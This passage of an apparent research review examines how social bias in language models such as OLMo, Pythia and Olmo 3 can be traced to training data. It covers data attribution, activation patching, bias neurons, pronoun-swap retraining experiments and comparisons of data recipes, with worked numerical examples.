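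For social bias, the case for immediate corrections is strong. A developer can show that a correction works by comparing corrected and uncorrected models, without knowing where the bias came from. But the developer cannot infer the bias's origin from the correction. If fine-tuning reduces a bias that the model acquired from web text, the web text is still its source. The case for theory depends partly on progress that has not happened yet. The best example of successful prediction in the *Position* paper concerns a model's overall error, which developers can forecast from its size and computing budget, but nobody can yet forecast a bias score this way.

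### What checkpoints can still establish

Checkpoints help researchers choose when to intervene. Nadkarni and colleagues used them to find the point at which OLMo 2 models began to get a fact consistently right, and then changed the training text just before it. For the overall CrowS-Pairs score, the first ten billion tokens are a sensible place to start. But in shuffled data, the text in this stretch resembles the text that follows, so removing every stereotype from it might only delay the bias.

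Checkpoints can also rule out causes that come too late. Training on a text has no effect before it happens, an assumption that Lesci and colleagues state formally. If a bias is already at full strength in the base model, SFT did not create it, though SFT may have preserved the bias or changed how readily the model expresses it.

Under stronger assumptions, researchers can use checkpoints to estimate an effect. Lesci and colleagues estimated memorisation with a method from economics called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average log-probability of a set of texts rises from −300 to −280 while the model trains on them. Over the same period, the average for texts it never trains on rises from −302 to −292. General improvement explains 10 points of the first set's 20-point rise, and the other 10 are the effect of memorisation. The calculation assumes that both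 sets would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

Studies of social bias rarely have such a comparison group, because stereotypes occur throughout the training text and material about one group can change how a model describes another. The method might work if a developer introduced a source about a single nationality at a known training step. Scores for other nationalities could then show how much that nationality's score would have changed without the source, provided the source did not affect the other scores too.

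### What a causal experiment requires

An experiment has to meet several conditions before a difference between two models counts as the effect of a change in training:

- It changes one thing at a time. In *Pythia*, Biderman and colleagues explain that they edited pronouns in otherwise identical text because comparing two different datasets would have changed many possible causes at once. Deleting whole documents is less precise than editing words, since it also changes the frequency of other words and the balance of topics.
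- It includes a matched run without the change. Both runs need the same starting point, the same order for the unchanged text and the same learning-rate schedule. The researchers behind *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a modified version of OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps and lowered its learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. AI2's original run was much longer and still had a high learning rate at that point. To make the comparison fair, they took the original checkpoint from step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate in the same way. In *KletterMix* (2026), five runs started from one Olmo 3 7B checkpoint and differed only in how much of the text the researchers replaced. All five began with a fresh optimizer state, so they are comparable with one another but not with AI2's own continuation.
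- The lineage of every model is known. Yahia and colleagues discovered that the published OLMo 2 1B base model does not match the final checkpoint of the mid-training run from which it supposedly came. They suspect that this contributes to the change in scores at the start of fine-tuning. They also excluded three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B that performed like an untrained model, unlike the checkpoints around them.
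- Researchers repeat both the changed and the unchanged run. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated training from the same checkpoint on the same text in the same order. They attribute this to small irregularities that arise when many processors share the work.
- The measure is valid in every version of the experiment. The Index developers trained two models from one checkpoint and added 7% instruction data to the text of one of them. Its MMLU score was 7 points higher than the other model's, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, was 5 points lower. If a change in the data also makes a model better at multiple-choice questions, its BBQ score may move for that reason alone.
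- Researchers state their prediction beforehand. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet together give 14 scores for separate types of bias. If a change had no effect on any of them and the scores were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level would still be about 51%. A prediction that names the type of bias and the direction of the change prevents a researcher from picking out that one difference afterwards.

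## Can the source of a bias be found without retraining the model?

Researchers can narrow down the source of a bias in an existing model, but they cannot confirm it without changing the training. They can search the training text for passages that might be responsible, or look inside the network for the parts that produce the biased output.

### Comparing the training text with the output

The simplest method is to count how often the training text links a group with a trait, then check whether the model links them in similar proportions. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for gender and 220 occupations in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, using the first OLMo model with 7 billion weights and its training corpus, Dolma. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male words (such as "he" and "uncle") and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then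 gave the base model openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and looked for the same words in its continuations. They collected over three million texts from the base model and two fine-tuned versions of it.

In the Dolma sample, only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The base model's output correlated strongly with these proportions, and changing the prompts or the randomness settings made little difference. The output was also more lopsided than the data, with occupations an average of 35 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 25 in the sample.

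Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, but part of it may come from how they counted. They counted every gendered word in Dolma, but discarded texts in the model's output that contained both male and female words. Suppose every text has three gendered words, each with an independent 70% chance of being male. Then 34.3% of the texts have only male words and 2.7% have only female words, so 93% of the texts that remain are male. The distortion would be smaller in real texts, which usually use one gender for each person, but it would still make the output look more lopsided.

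Counting words also doesn't track whom a pronoun refers to, so "The nurse told him to sit down" counts as a male mention of a nurse. The list of occupations also includes words with other common meanings, such as "model" and "principal". Even perfect counts would show only a correlation.

### Searching for likely documents

Retrieval means searching the training text for documents that resemble a given behaviour. The strictest version looks for word-for-word matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared moral judgments by the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model with its training text in this way. It found little overlap, mostly in the reasoning around a judgment rather than in the judgment itself. An exact search therefore reveals little about where such judgments come from.

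Looser searches find more candidate documents, which researchers can test by replacing them and repeating that stretch of training. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that contained both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This changed only 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, and accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

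They then replaced every document that contained either name, between 17.3% and 43.7% of the total, and this suppressed the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the models had not become worse in general. Documents with only one of the two names had evidently contributed to the learning, and a search for documents with both names misses them.

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues tried two standard retrieval methods. The first, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and its answer, giving rare words more weight. The second, Dense Passage Retriever, uses trained models to turn questions and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how similar the lists are. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. The table gives accuracy on questions that the original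 model had learned to answer by that point:

| Model and test | Same text again | Without BM25's top documents | Without the retriever's top documents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
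| OLMo 2 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Removing the documents that BM25 chose eliminated 22% to 66% of the accuracy above the baseline, compared with 6% to 48% for the other method. BM25, the simpler method, did better in all six cases, and exploratory tests with 2,000 documents per question gave much the same results. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from text the models were trained on before the restart.

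Retrieval may work even less well for stereotypes, because an exam question usually contains distinctive words, while a story like the one about the pensioner and the helpdesk may share none with the test sentence. Word matching can still be useful for bias, since swapping the pronouns in documents that mention a profession reduced gender bias in the same study.

### How an influence estimate works

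Data attribution does not require a document to resemble the behaviour. It estimates how much training on the document changed the model, usually from gradients. For the pair "My grandfather finds computers confusing / easy", a basic estimate has four steps:

1. Choose a number to explain. Here it is *f*, the log-probability of the "confusing" sentence minus that of the "easy" one.
2. Calculate the gradient of *f*, written ∇*f*. For each weight, it gives the rate at which *f* rises as that weight increases.
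3. For a training document *z*, calculate *g*(*z*), the gradient of the model's error on that document. A simple training step on *z* changes the weights by −η*g*(*z*), where η is the learning rate.
4. Multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the products:

Change in *f* ≈ −η × [∇*f* · *g*(*z*)]

Take an invented model with only two weights, where ∇*f* is (3, −1) and η is 0.01:

| Document | *g*(*z*) | Estimated change in *f* |
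|---|---|---|
| Joke about a pensioner and a printer | (−2, 1) | −0.01 × (−6 − 1) = +0.07 |
| Obituary of a retired programmer | (1, 2) | −0.01 × (3 − 2) = −0.01 |

A training step on the joke would make the "confusing" sentence about 7% more probable relative to the "easy" one. A step on the obituary would make it about 1% less probable.

This estimate ignores the rest of the training data, which may move the weights back. Influence functions, the classical method, correct for this by using ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), where *H* is a matrix that describes how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate *H* and compress the gradients into much shorter lists, which introduces errors.

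Earlier research cited by Nadkarni and colleagues found that influence methods were sometimes no better than BM25 at finding relevant documents and could give high scores to documents that did not state the fact in question. Those high scores may not be a fault, because the models learned from documents with only one of the two names, which did not state the fact either.

### Average influence and influence in one run

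As with memorisation, a document's influence can mean its average effect over many training runs or its effect in the run that produced a particular model. In the earlier notation, with *T* for the final step and *s*₀ for the seed of the actual run:

Average influence = average over seeds *s* of [Y(*d*, *s*, *T*) − Y(*d* without *z*, *s*, *T*)]

Influence in this run = Y(*d*, *s*₀, *T*) − Y(*d* without *z*, *s*₀, *T*)

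The two can differ because text seen late in training tends to have more influence. Suppose that the joke about the printer raises *f* by 0.05 if it falls in the last tenth of the run and by 0.005 if it comes earlier. Its average influence is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095. If it fell in the last tenth of the actual run, its influence on the released model was about five times that average. Biderman and colleagues write that studies often confuse the two. The four-step estimate, calculated on a finished model, predicts what one more training step on the document would do now, so it doesn't measure either of them exactly.

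Ilyas and Engstrom designed *MAGIC* (2025) to estimate the influence of training data in a single run. On a small image dataset, tracing one test example took three to five times as much compute as training the model. At that rate, applying it to a pretraining run would take more compute than repeating the run without a suspect source, but it would score every document at once.

### Pooling the scores

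*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied data attribution to Olmo 3 7B. It studied social reasoning, not social bias, using SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For comparison, it used ARC-Challenge and the science and social science parts of MMLU.

They considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They scored up to 10,000 documents from each category, about 5.7 million in total, and averaged the scores within each category. Averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of independent scores. If the random error in one score is 50 times as large as the true value, averaging 10,000 scores reduces it to half the true value. Averaging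 does not reduce errors that shift all the scores in the same direction.

Social reasoning depended on different text from the other three abilities. The 576 category averages for SocialIQA correlated at no more than 0.22 with those for any other test, while the other three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. SocialIQA's highest average was for documents on literature in a customer-support format, at 16 standard deviations above the mean across categories. The same category was below the mean on the other three tests.

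These averages measure influence per document. The largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, according to the study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). A rare kind of text can therefore rank first even if it contributed little to the model overall.

Matlin and colleagues then tested the scores by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. In each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents with unlearning 1,000 random ones, according to the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026). They ran each comparison with three seeds.

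| Test | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning the high-scoring documents (median) |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points |
| MMLU, science | 0.20 points |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points |

The scores for SocialIQA passed the test because unlearning 200 chosen documents lowered performance more than unlearning 1,000 random ones. The effect was weak or absent for MMLU and slightly reversed for ARC-Challenge. Matlin and colleagues call these results partial validation. Unlearning also starts with a model already trained on the documents, so the result may differ from a model that was never trained on them.

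The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A similar study of bias could replace the SocialIQA questions with matched sentence pairs. It might show that a stereotype depends more on jokes than on news reports, but it could not reliably identify which jokes were responsible.

### Activation patching

The second family of methods looks at how the model processes a sentence, not at the training text. A language model works in layers. For every token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next layer. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones affect the output.

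Yahia and colleagues used it on StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession. In "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", "Italy" is the group word. They ran each sentence, and its version with "diligent", through the model in three ways:

1. In the clean pass, they ran the sentence normally and saved the activations.
2. In the corrupted pass, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", so that the model had trouble telling which country the sentence was about.
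3. In the patched pass, they added the noise again but restored one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean pass.

In each pass they calculated the mean log-probability difference (LPD) between the stereotyped sentences and the others. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation brings back:

NIE = (LPD restored − LPD corrupted) / (LPD clean − LPD corrupted)

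If the LPD is 0.40 in the clean pass, 0.10 in the corrupted pass and 0.34 in the patched pass, the NIE is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8, so restoring this activation alone recovers 80% of what the noise removed. An NIE of 0 means restoring the activation made no difference, and a negative value means it moved the preference further from its clean value. The measure becomes unreliable when the noise has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

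A point in the model can have a high NIE without storing the stereotype. Restoring the activation for "Italy" in an early layer brings back all the information the model needs about the word, including its spelling and location. The later layers can then produce the stereotype as usual.

Yahia and colleagues applied this method to base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The NIE followed almost the same pattern across the layers before and after fine-tuning. They also patched between the two versions of each model, for example by copying a clean activation from the base model into the corrupted pass of the fine-tuned one. This can work because the fine-tuned model began with the base model's weights, so its activations still have similar meanings. Patching in either direction restored about as much of the preference as patching within one model.

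The fine-tuned models could therefore still use the base models' activations to produce the bias, although its strength had changed modestly. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not replace the internal process behind these preferences. But a restored activation contains much more than a stereotype, so the test could miss small changes in how the model represents the stereotype.

### Bias neurons in Olmo 3

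Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for much smaller parts. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that produces one number, and Olmo 3 7B has about 352,000 of the kind they studied. They gave the model prompts such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". To find out how much of the gap depends on one neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value *a* in *m* equal steps and added up the slopes:

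Contribution = (*a*/*m*) × [slope at *a*/*m* + slope at 2*a*/*m* + … + slope at *a*]

The slope is the rate at which the gap grows as the neuron's activation increases. With *a* = 2, four steps and slopes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, the neuron's contribution is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, or about 4 percentage points of the gap.

Gamboa and colleagues took the 500 neurons with the largest contributions, set their activations to zero and tested the model on BBQ in four languages. Their score for questions without enough information is:

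Score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of unfounded guesses that follow the stereotype − 1)

In the earlier BBQ example, where 70 of 100 answers were correct and 24 of the 30 guesses followed the stereotype, the bias score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Silencing the neurons lowered Olmo 3 7B's average score from 0.39 to 0.29 on the stereotypes for which it was most biased, and its accuracy on tests of general knowledge fell by 1.5 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07, but accuracy fell by 10.3 points, so many of those neurons probably had other functions too.

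Gamboa and colleagues then located the bias neurons in eight fine-tuning checkpoints of Olmo 3. Most were in the last layers, and their distribution hardly changed across the checkpoints, apart from a slight decline at layer 31. The researchers conclude that the model largely acquired its internal patterns of bias during pretraining.

The comparison is too narrow to support that conclusion. It included no pretraining checkpoints, which the paper describes as unavailable, although AI2 has released them. The checkpoints end at step 400, which suggests they all come from one short stage, probably RLVR. If so, the comparison cannot detect changes that SFT or DPO had already made. The number of bias neurons in each layer could also stay stable even if different neurons were involved.

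### Why the network does not reveal the text

Patching and silencing are interventions in which a researcher changes one activation, keeps everything else the same and measures the result, so any difference is an effect of that activation. But neither method changes the training text or the weights, and the text can affect the model's answer only through the weights.

Suppose patching shows that an activation in layer 9 carries the link between "grandfather" and "confusing". The model could have learned this link from sentences containing both words or from other text. Either source could lead to the same activation, so we could not tell from the patching result which one the model learned from.

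Patching between checkpoints from before and after a training stage can show whether that stage altered the process behind a bias. To choose between sources within the stage, a researcher can use attribution or retrieval to identify candidate texts, but then has to change those texts and retrain the model.

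## What happens when the text is changed and training is repeated?

Two research teams have changed the gender of pronouns in a stretch of a model's training text and then trained the model on that stretch again. The model's gender bias scores fell in both cases. These experiments are the most direct evidence that pretraining text affects social bias, but they do not show how the bias first arose or how long the change would last.

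### Swapping pronouns at the end of Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues ran the first of these experiments for *Pythia*. They used models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, all trained on a version of the corpus without near-identical documents. For each model, they loaded the checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, which left the last 7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps, to repeat.

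They repeated this stretch with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. "He said his car had broken down" became "She said her car had broken down", while feminine pronouns stayed as they were. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also ran a longer version that covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

The arithmetic of a training step shows why this could weaken a stereotype. At each position, training raises the model's score for the token that came next, with a push proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 20% after "The plumber said that" and 80% after "The nurse said that". If the next word is "she" both times, the push is four times as large in the plumber sentence (0.8 compared with 0.2). "She" becomes more probable in both sentences,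 but its score rises faster in the plumber sentence, so the gap between the two professions narrows.

Biderman and colleagues tested the models on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs and on WinoBias. They turned WinoBias into a choice between two pronouns. For example, they gave the model a sentence about a mover and a librarian, then asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The WinoBias score is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped pronoun, so 50% means no bias.

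The WinoBias score fell at all four sizes. The largest model's score dropped from above 50% to below it as the model trained on the altered text, meaning it came to prefer pronouns that contradict the stereotype. The CrowS-Pairs gender score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, hardly changed.

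The WinoBias score can also fall because a model favors one pronoun regardless of the job. A model that always answered "her" would match the stereotype for every librarian and contradict it for every mover. If half the questions were about each kind of job, it would score 50%, the same as an unbiased model. Training on text with few masculine pronouns could well produce this habit. But the habit alone could not take the score below 50% on a balanced set of questions, so the largest model had probably also changed how it linked particular jobs with pronouns.

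Biderman and colleagues suggest that the swap affected larger models more because of their greater capacity, but they use capacity to explain opposite patterns. They suggest that larger models are less biased on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, and more biased on CrowS-Pairs because they learn the correlations in their text more strongly. The experiment does not test either explanation. Biderman and colleagues also do not report repeating any runs, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

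### A general recipe

Nadkarni and colleagues turned this method into a general recipe in *Rewriting History* and used it for their tests on facts and exam questions as well as for gender bias. Call the checkpoint where retraining starts *M*₀, the original run's next checkpoint *M*₁, and the text between them *D*. The recipe has four steps:

1. Select the test items on which *M*₁ shows the behaviour in question.
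2. Find the documents in *D* that match at least one of these items. The hypothesis determines what counts as a match, such as a mention of a profession in the item.
3. Alter the matching documents and leave the others alone. The new text *D*′ contains, for every document *d* in *D*, the altered version of *d* if it matches an item and *d* itself if it does not.
4. Retrain from *M*₀ on *D*′, with the original optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, to obtain a new checkpoint *M*₁′. Test it on the selected items.

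For gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues selected WinoBias items on which the model resolved the stereotyped sentence correctly and its anti-stereotyped counterpart incorrectly. They found every document that mentioned one of the professions in those items and switched all the pronouns of the stereotyped gender, so "she" became "he" in a document that mentioned a nurse, and "he" became "she" in one that mentioned a carpenter. They ran the two kinds of swap as separate experiments.

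Some pronouns have more than one counterpart. For example, "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". The researchers therefore used a program that analyses grammar to choose between them.

| Model | Steps repeated | Stereotype of the professions | Selected items | Documents altered | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 5,500 to 6,000 | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
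| OLMo 2 1B | 5,500 to 6,000 | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2,000 to 2,150 | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2,000 to 2,150 | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Each experiment was run three times. In all four cases, the gap in accuracy between the stereotyped sentences and their counterparts narrowed. The smaller model had both the larger gap and the larger reduction.

This is the opposite of the pattern in Pythia, but it is weak evidence about model size. The 7B model was retrained for fewer steps, starting from an earlier point in training, and its results depend on only 18 items, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by more than 5 points. Neither paper gives the values behind its gender charts, so the direction of these effects is better documented than their size.

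### Why the unaltered text needs a rerun too

Comparing the new checkpoint *M*₁′ only with the original *M*₁ would be misleading for the selected items, because Nadkarni and colleagues chose them for showing bias in the original model. On those items, the original model gets every stereotyped sentence right and every twin wrong, so its gap is 100 points by definition. Some of its answers were close calls that could change in any rerun, so the gap could shrink even if the text stayed the same.

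This happened with the exam questions, where accuracy on the selected items fell by 10 to 22 points in reruns on the same text. A fair comparison is therefore between reruns on altered text and reruns on unaltered text. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Stereotyped sentences correct | Twins correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Reruns on unaltered text (average) | 92% | 14% | 78 points |
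| Reruns on altered text (average) | 80% | 38% | 42 points |

The swap reduced the gap by 36 points. A comparison with the original checkpoint would have given 58, but 22 of those points come from how the researchers chose the items. Because they chose the items with the clearest bias, the result applies only to those items, and the effect on the whole benchmark would probably be smaller. The Pythia experiment avoided this problem because Biderman and colleagues did not choose items based on the model's answers.

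### Did pronouns cause the original bias?

The experiments show that changing pronouns in the training text changes these bias scores. This does not establish where the bias came from, because changing the pronouns could alter the scores even if something else had caused the bias.

In both experiments, the models were already biased when they reached the altered text. The Pythia corpus without near-identical documents contains about 207 billion tokens, and the run used about 300 billion, so the altered text came in the second pass, after the models had trained on the same documents with their original pronouns. Nadkarni and colleagues restarted OLMo 2 1B much earlier, at step 5,500, but more than half of the rise in its overall CrowS-Pairs score had already occurred by then.

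Changing the text before training starts is a better test of where the bias comes from. Trhlik and colleagues did this with their small BERT-like model. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender switched, which made the corpus 59% larger and balanced the two genders. They also trained a control model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences.

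The balanced corpus clearly reduced the model's combined score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. So the gender balance of the text contributed to the bias this model acquired. However, the model and its corpus are small, and larger models may learn more of their bias from text that contains no explicit link between a gender and a job.

It is also unclear which effect of the swap lowers the scores. Swapping pronouns makes "she" more common overall and changes which professions occur near it. Nadkarni and colleagues altered only documents that mentioned the chosen professions, but they switched the pronouns of everyone in those documents, including people such as a carpenter's brother or a nurse's mother.

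A further control could separate the two explanations by switching the same number of pronouns in documents that mention no profession. If the bias fell just as much, the overall frequency of "she" would be responsible. If it hardly changed, the link between pronouns and professions would be the better explanation.

### Side effects of the edits

Biderman and colleagues changed pronouns but not nouns or names, which produced odd sentences. For example, "The king lifted his crown" became "The king lifted her crown". A model trained on many such sentences may learn that a noun's gender does not reliably predict the pronoun that follows. Its bias score could then fall partly because it has become worse at grammar.

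LAMBADA is unlikely to reveal this, because few of its passages depend on the gender of a pronoun. The gender agreement test from BLiMP would be a better check.

Pythia's swap also went in only one direction, and it left the largest model with a new bias, a preference for pronouns that contradict the stereotype. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) found a similar over-correction in smaller models, which became more likely to complete male-stereotyped sentences with female words after fine-tuning on debiased text.

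A two-way swap keeps the original sentence and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes using this method to continue pretraining BERT-type models on news sentences that contained gendered words and one of 60 occupations. For example, "The guy programmed at his computer" stayed in the text, and "the woman programmed at her computer" was added. The swap changes nouns as well as pronouns so that the new sentence makes sense.

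But adding sentences also makes the corpus larger and more repetitive. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, random duplicates lowered language performance as much as gender-switched copies did, which suggests that repetition was the main reason for the loss.

More careful editing may also reduce bias further. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), a method that accounts for the context of each swap lowered every measure of the models' internal bias more than the standard two-way swap did, without making their language less fluent. This complicates experiments on the causes of bias, because the result depends on the quality of the edit as well as on the gender balance of the text.

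### Does it matter when the text changes?

Pythia's main swap covered 21 billion tokens at the end of a run, while the OLMo 2 1B swap covered about 1 billion near the beginning. But the altered text made up a similar share of everything each model had trained on by the time of testing: 7% for the Pythia models, 8.3% for OLMo 2 1B (500 of 6,000 steps) and 7.0% for OLMo 2 7B (150 of 2,150 steps). The results therefore show the effect of changing recent text that makes up a noticeable share of a model's training so far.

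Altering text that a model sees late in training may have a larger effect, since Lesci and colleagues found that the Pythia models had best memorised the texts from the end of their first pass through the data. But Pythia's learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by the last 7% of the run, so each altered batch changed the weights less than it would have midway through training.

In another test of memorisation, Biderman and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted how often it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They had expected more of the reproduced sequences to come from late in training, but these were spread evenly over the run. Exact reproduction is a stricter measure, and it may depend mostly on text that occurs many times in the corpus.

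In the longer run of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, the swap both started earlier and lasted longer, so the effect of timing cannot be separated from the effect of length. Testing timing alone would require swaps of equal length at different points in training.

### Would the change last?

Biderman and colleagues tested their models at the end of training, and Nadkarni and colleagues tested theirs immediately after the altered stretch. Neither team then resumed training on ordinary text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* followed bias over a long period of fine-tuning and found that the scores levelled off after 75 to 85 passes through the debiasing text. But the models were still training on that text, so this does not show what would happen if they returned to ordinary text.

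A researcher could alter the text used between steps 5,500 and 6,000 of OLMo 2 1B's training run, continue with the original text in its original order, and test the model at intervals. The effect of the change at each test is the difference between the model's result and the result from a run with unaltered text.

Suppose the swap lowers a bias score by 10 points at step 6,000. The table shows what three simple assumptions predict for later steps:

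| Step | Altered stretch as a share of all text so far | Effect if all text counts equally | Effect if it halves every 2,000 steps | Effect if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 8.3% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 8,000 | 6.3% | 7.5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 12,000 | 4.2% | 5 points | 1.3 points | 10 points |
| 60,000 | 0.8% | 1 point | 0 points | 10 points |

If the bias reflects the average of everything the model has read, later text will gradually dilute the effect of the swap. The effect may fade faster if the model also forgets what it learned from the altered text. It would be permanent if early training fixed some associations, but this seems the least likely outcome, because the original text contains the same stereotypes and the model would go on learning from them.

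Two additions would make the experiment more useful. In a second set of runs, the researcher could alter the same number of tokens just before the end of pretraining, to compare early changes with late ones. The researcher could also fine-tune the altered and unaltered models in the same way and test them again. If the difference between them disappeared, briefly changing the pretraining text would be of little use to a developer, even though it affected the base model.

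As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on social bias. Trhlik and colleagues trained their model on balanced text throughout and never returned to the original corpus. The design is feasible, since researchers cited by Nadkarni and colleagues have inserted synthetic text partway through pretraining to study how models learn and forget facts.

Until someone runs the experiment, the practical conclusion is only that a developer who wants a lasting change has better reason to alter the text throughout pretraining than during a short stretch of it.

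### Other kinds of bias

Yahia and colleagues note that the Pythia experiment covers only gender. Gender bias is also the easiest kind to study by editing text, because English has a small set of gendered pronouns with fairly clear counterparts.

Replacing one group's name with another's often makes a sentence false. If "Muslims fast during Ramadan" becomes "Christians fast during Ramadan", the model learns an error about religion as well as a different association. Swapping is also difficult for disability, because writers mention that someone is blind but rarely that someone can see. An editor could delete "blind" from a sentence, but would seldom find "sighted" in another sentence to replace with "blind".

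Trhlik and colleagues continued training BERT and two smaller models on Wikipedia text to which they had added sentences with either gendered or racial terms swapped. Both kinds of swap lowered the combined bias score, but swapping gendered terms lowered it more. Racial bias may depend less on individual words than gender bias does, or the list of racial terms may just have missed more of the relevant text.

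For biases like these, changing which sources a model trains on may be more practical than editing individual sentences in the training text. In Yahia and colleagues' comparison of data recipes, however, removing the same source affected gender and race scores differently.

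## Does the mix of training sources change the bias?

Changing the sources changes a model's stereotype score, usually by a few points. Among 25 models of the same size, each trained on a different data recipe, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%. It is much harder to tell which text was responsible, because a recipe that contains less of one source contains more of another.

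### Twenty-five recipes

The 25 models come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a project to find out whether small training runs can predict which recipe will work best in a larger model. The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on every recipe with three seeds, making 1,050 models in all. Among models of the same size, only the text and the seed vary. Each of the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens.

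The recipes start from a few public corpora. Dolma 1.7 combines web pages with other sources, including Reddit, code, mathematics and Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. C4, Falcon and DCLM-Baseline are differently filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The remaining recipes leave out a source, blend two corpora, or keep only the documents that a classifier rates highly.

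Magnusson and colleagues tested general ability, not social bias. Yahia and colleagues scored one finished 1B model per recipe on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Because they tested only one seed, differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The type of bias affected scores more than the recipe did. On CrowS-Pairs, every model scored at least 67.7% for disability and at most 49.5% for sexual orientation. This may be because most of the recipes rely heavily on text from the web. The test itself may also contribute, since even an untrained model scores far from 50% on some types of bias.

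### Removing a source

Four of the recipes are Dolma 1.7 with something taken out:

| Recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without Flan | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without code and mathematics | 56.5% | 61.6% |

Leaving Reddit out of the training data hardly changed the overall scores, but it did change the scores for particular groups. Gender scores came closer to 50% on both benchmarks. Race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so a researcher who used only one would have reached a conclusion about Reddit and racial bias that the other contradicted.

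All four removals raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance and the StereoSet score for religion. It would be odd if Reddit, Flan and code had each lowered the same two scores. One possible reason is that the full Dolma model, the baseline for all four comparisons, happened to score low on these small groups of items. Another is that every removal also left more room for web pages.

### What takes the removed source's place?

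If a model trains on a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, removing a source means replacing it with other text, and the result depends on which text that is.

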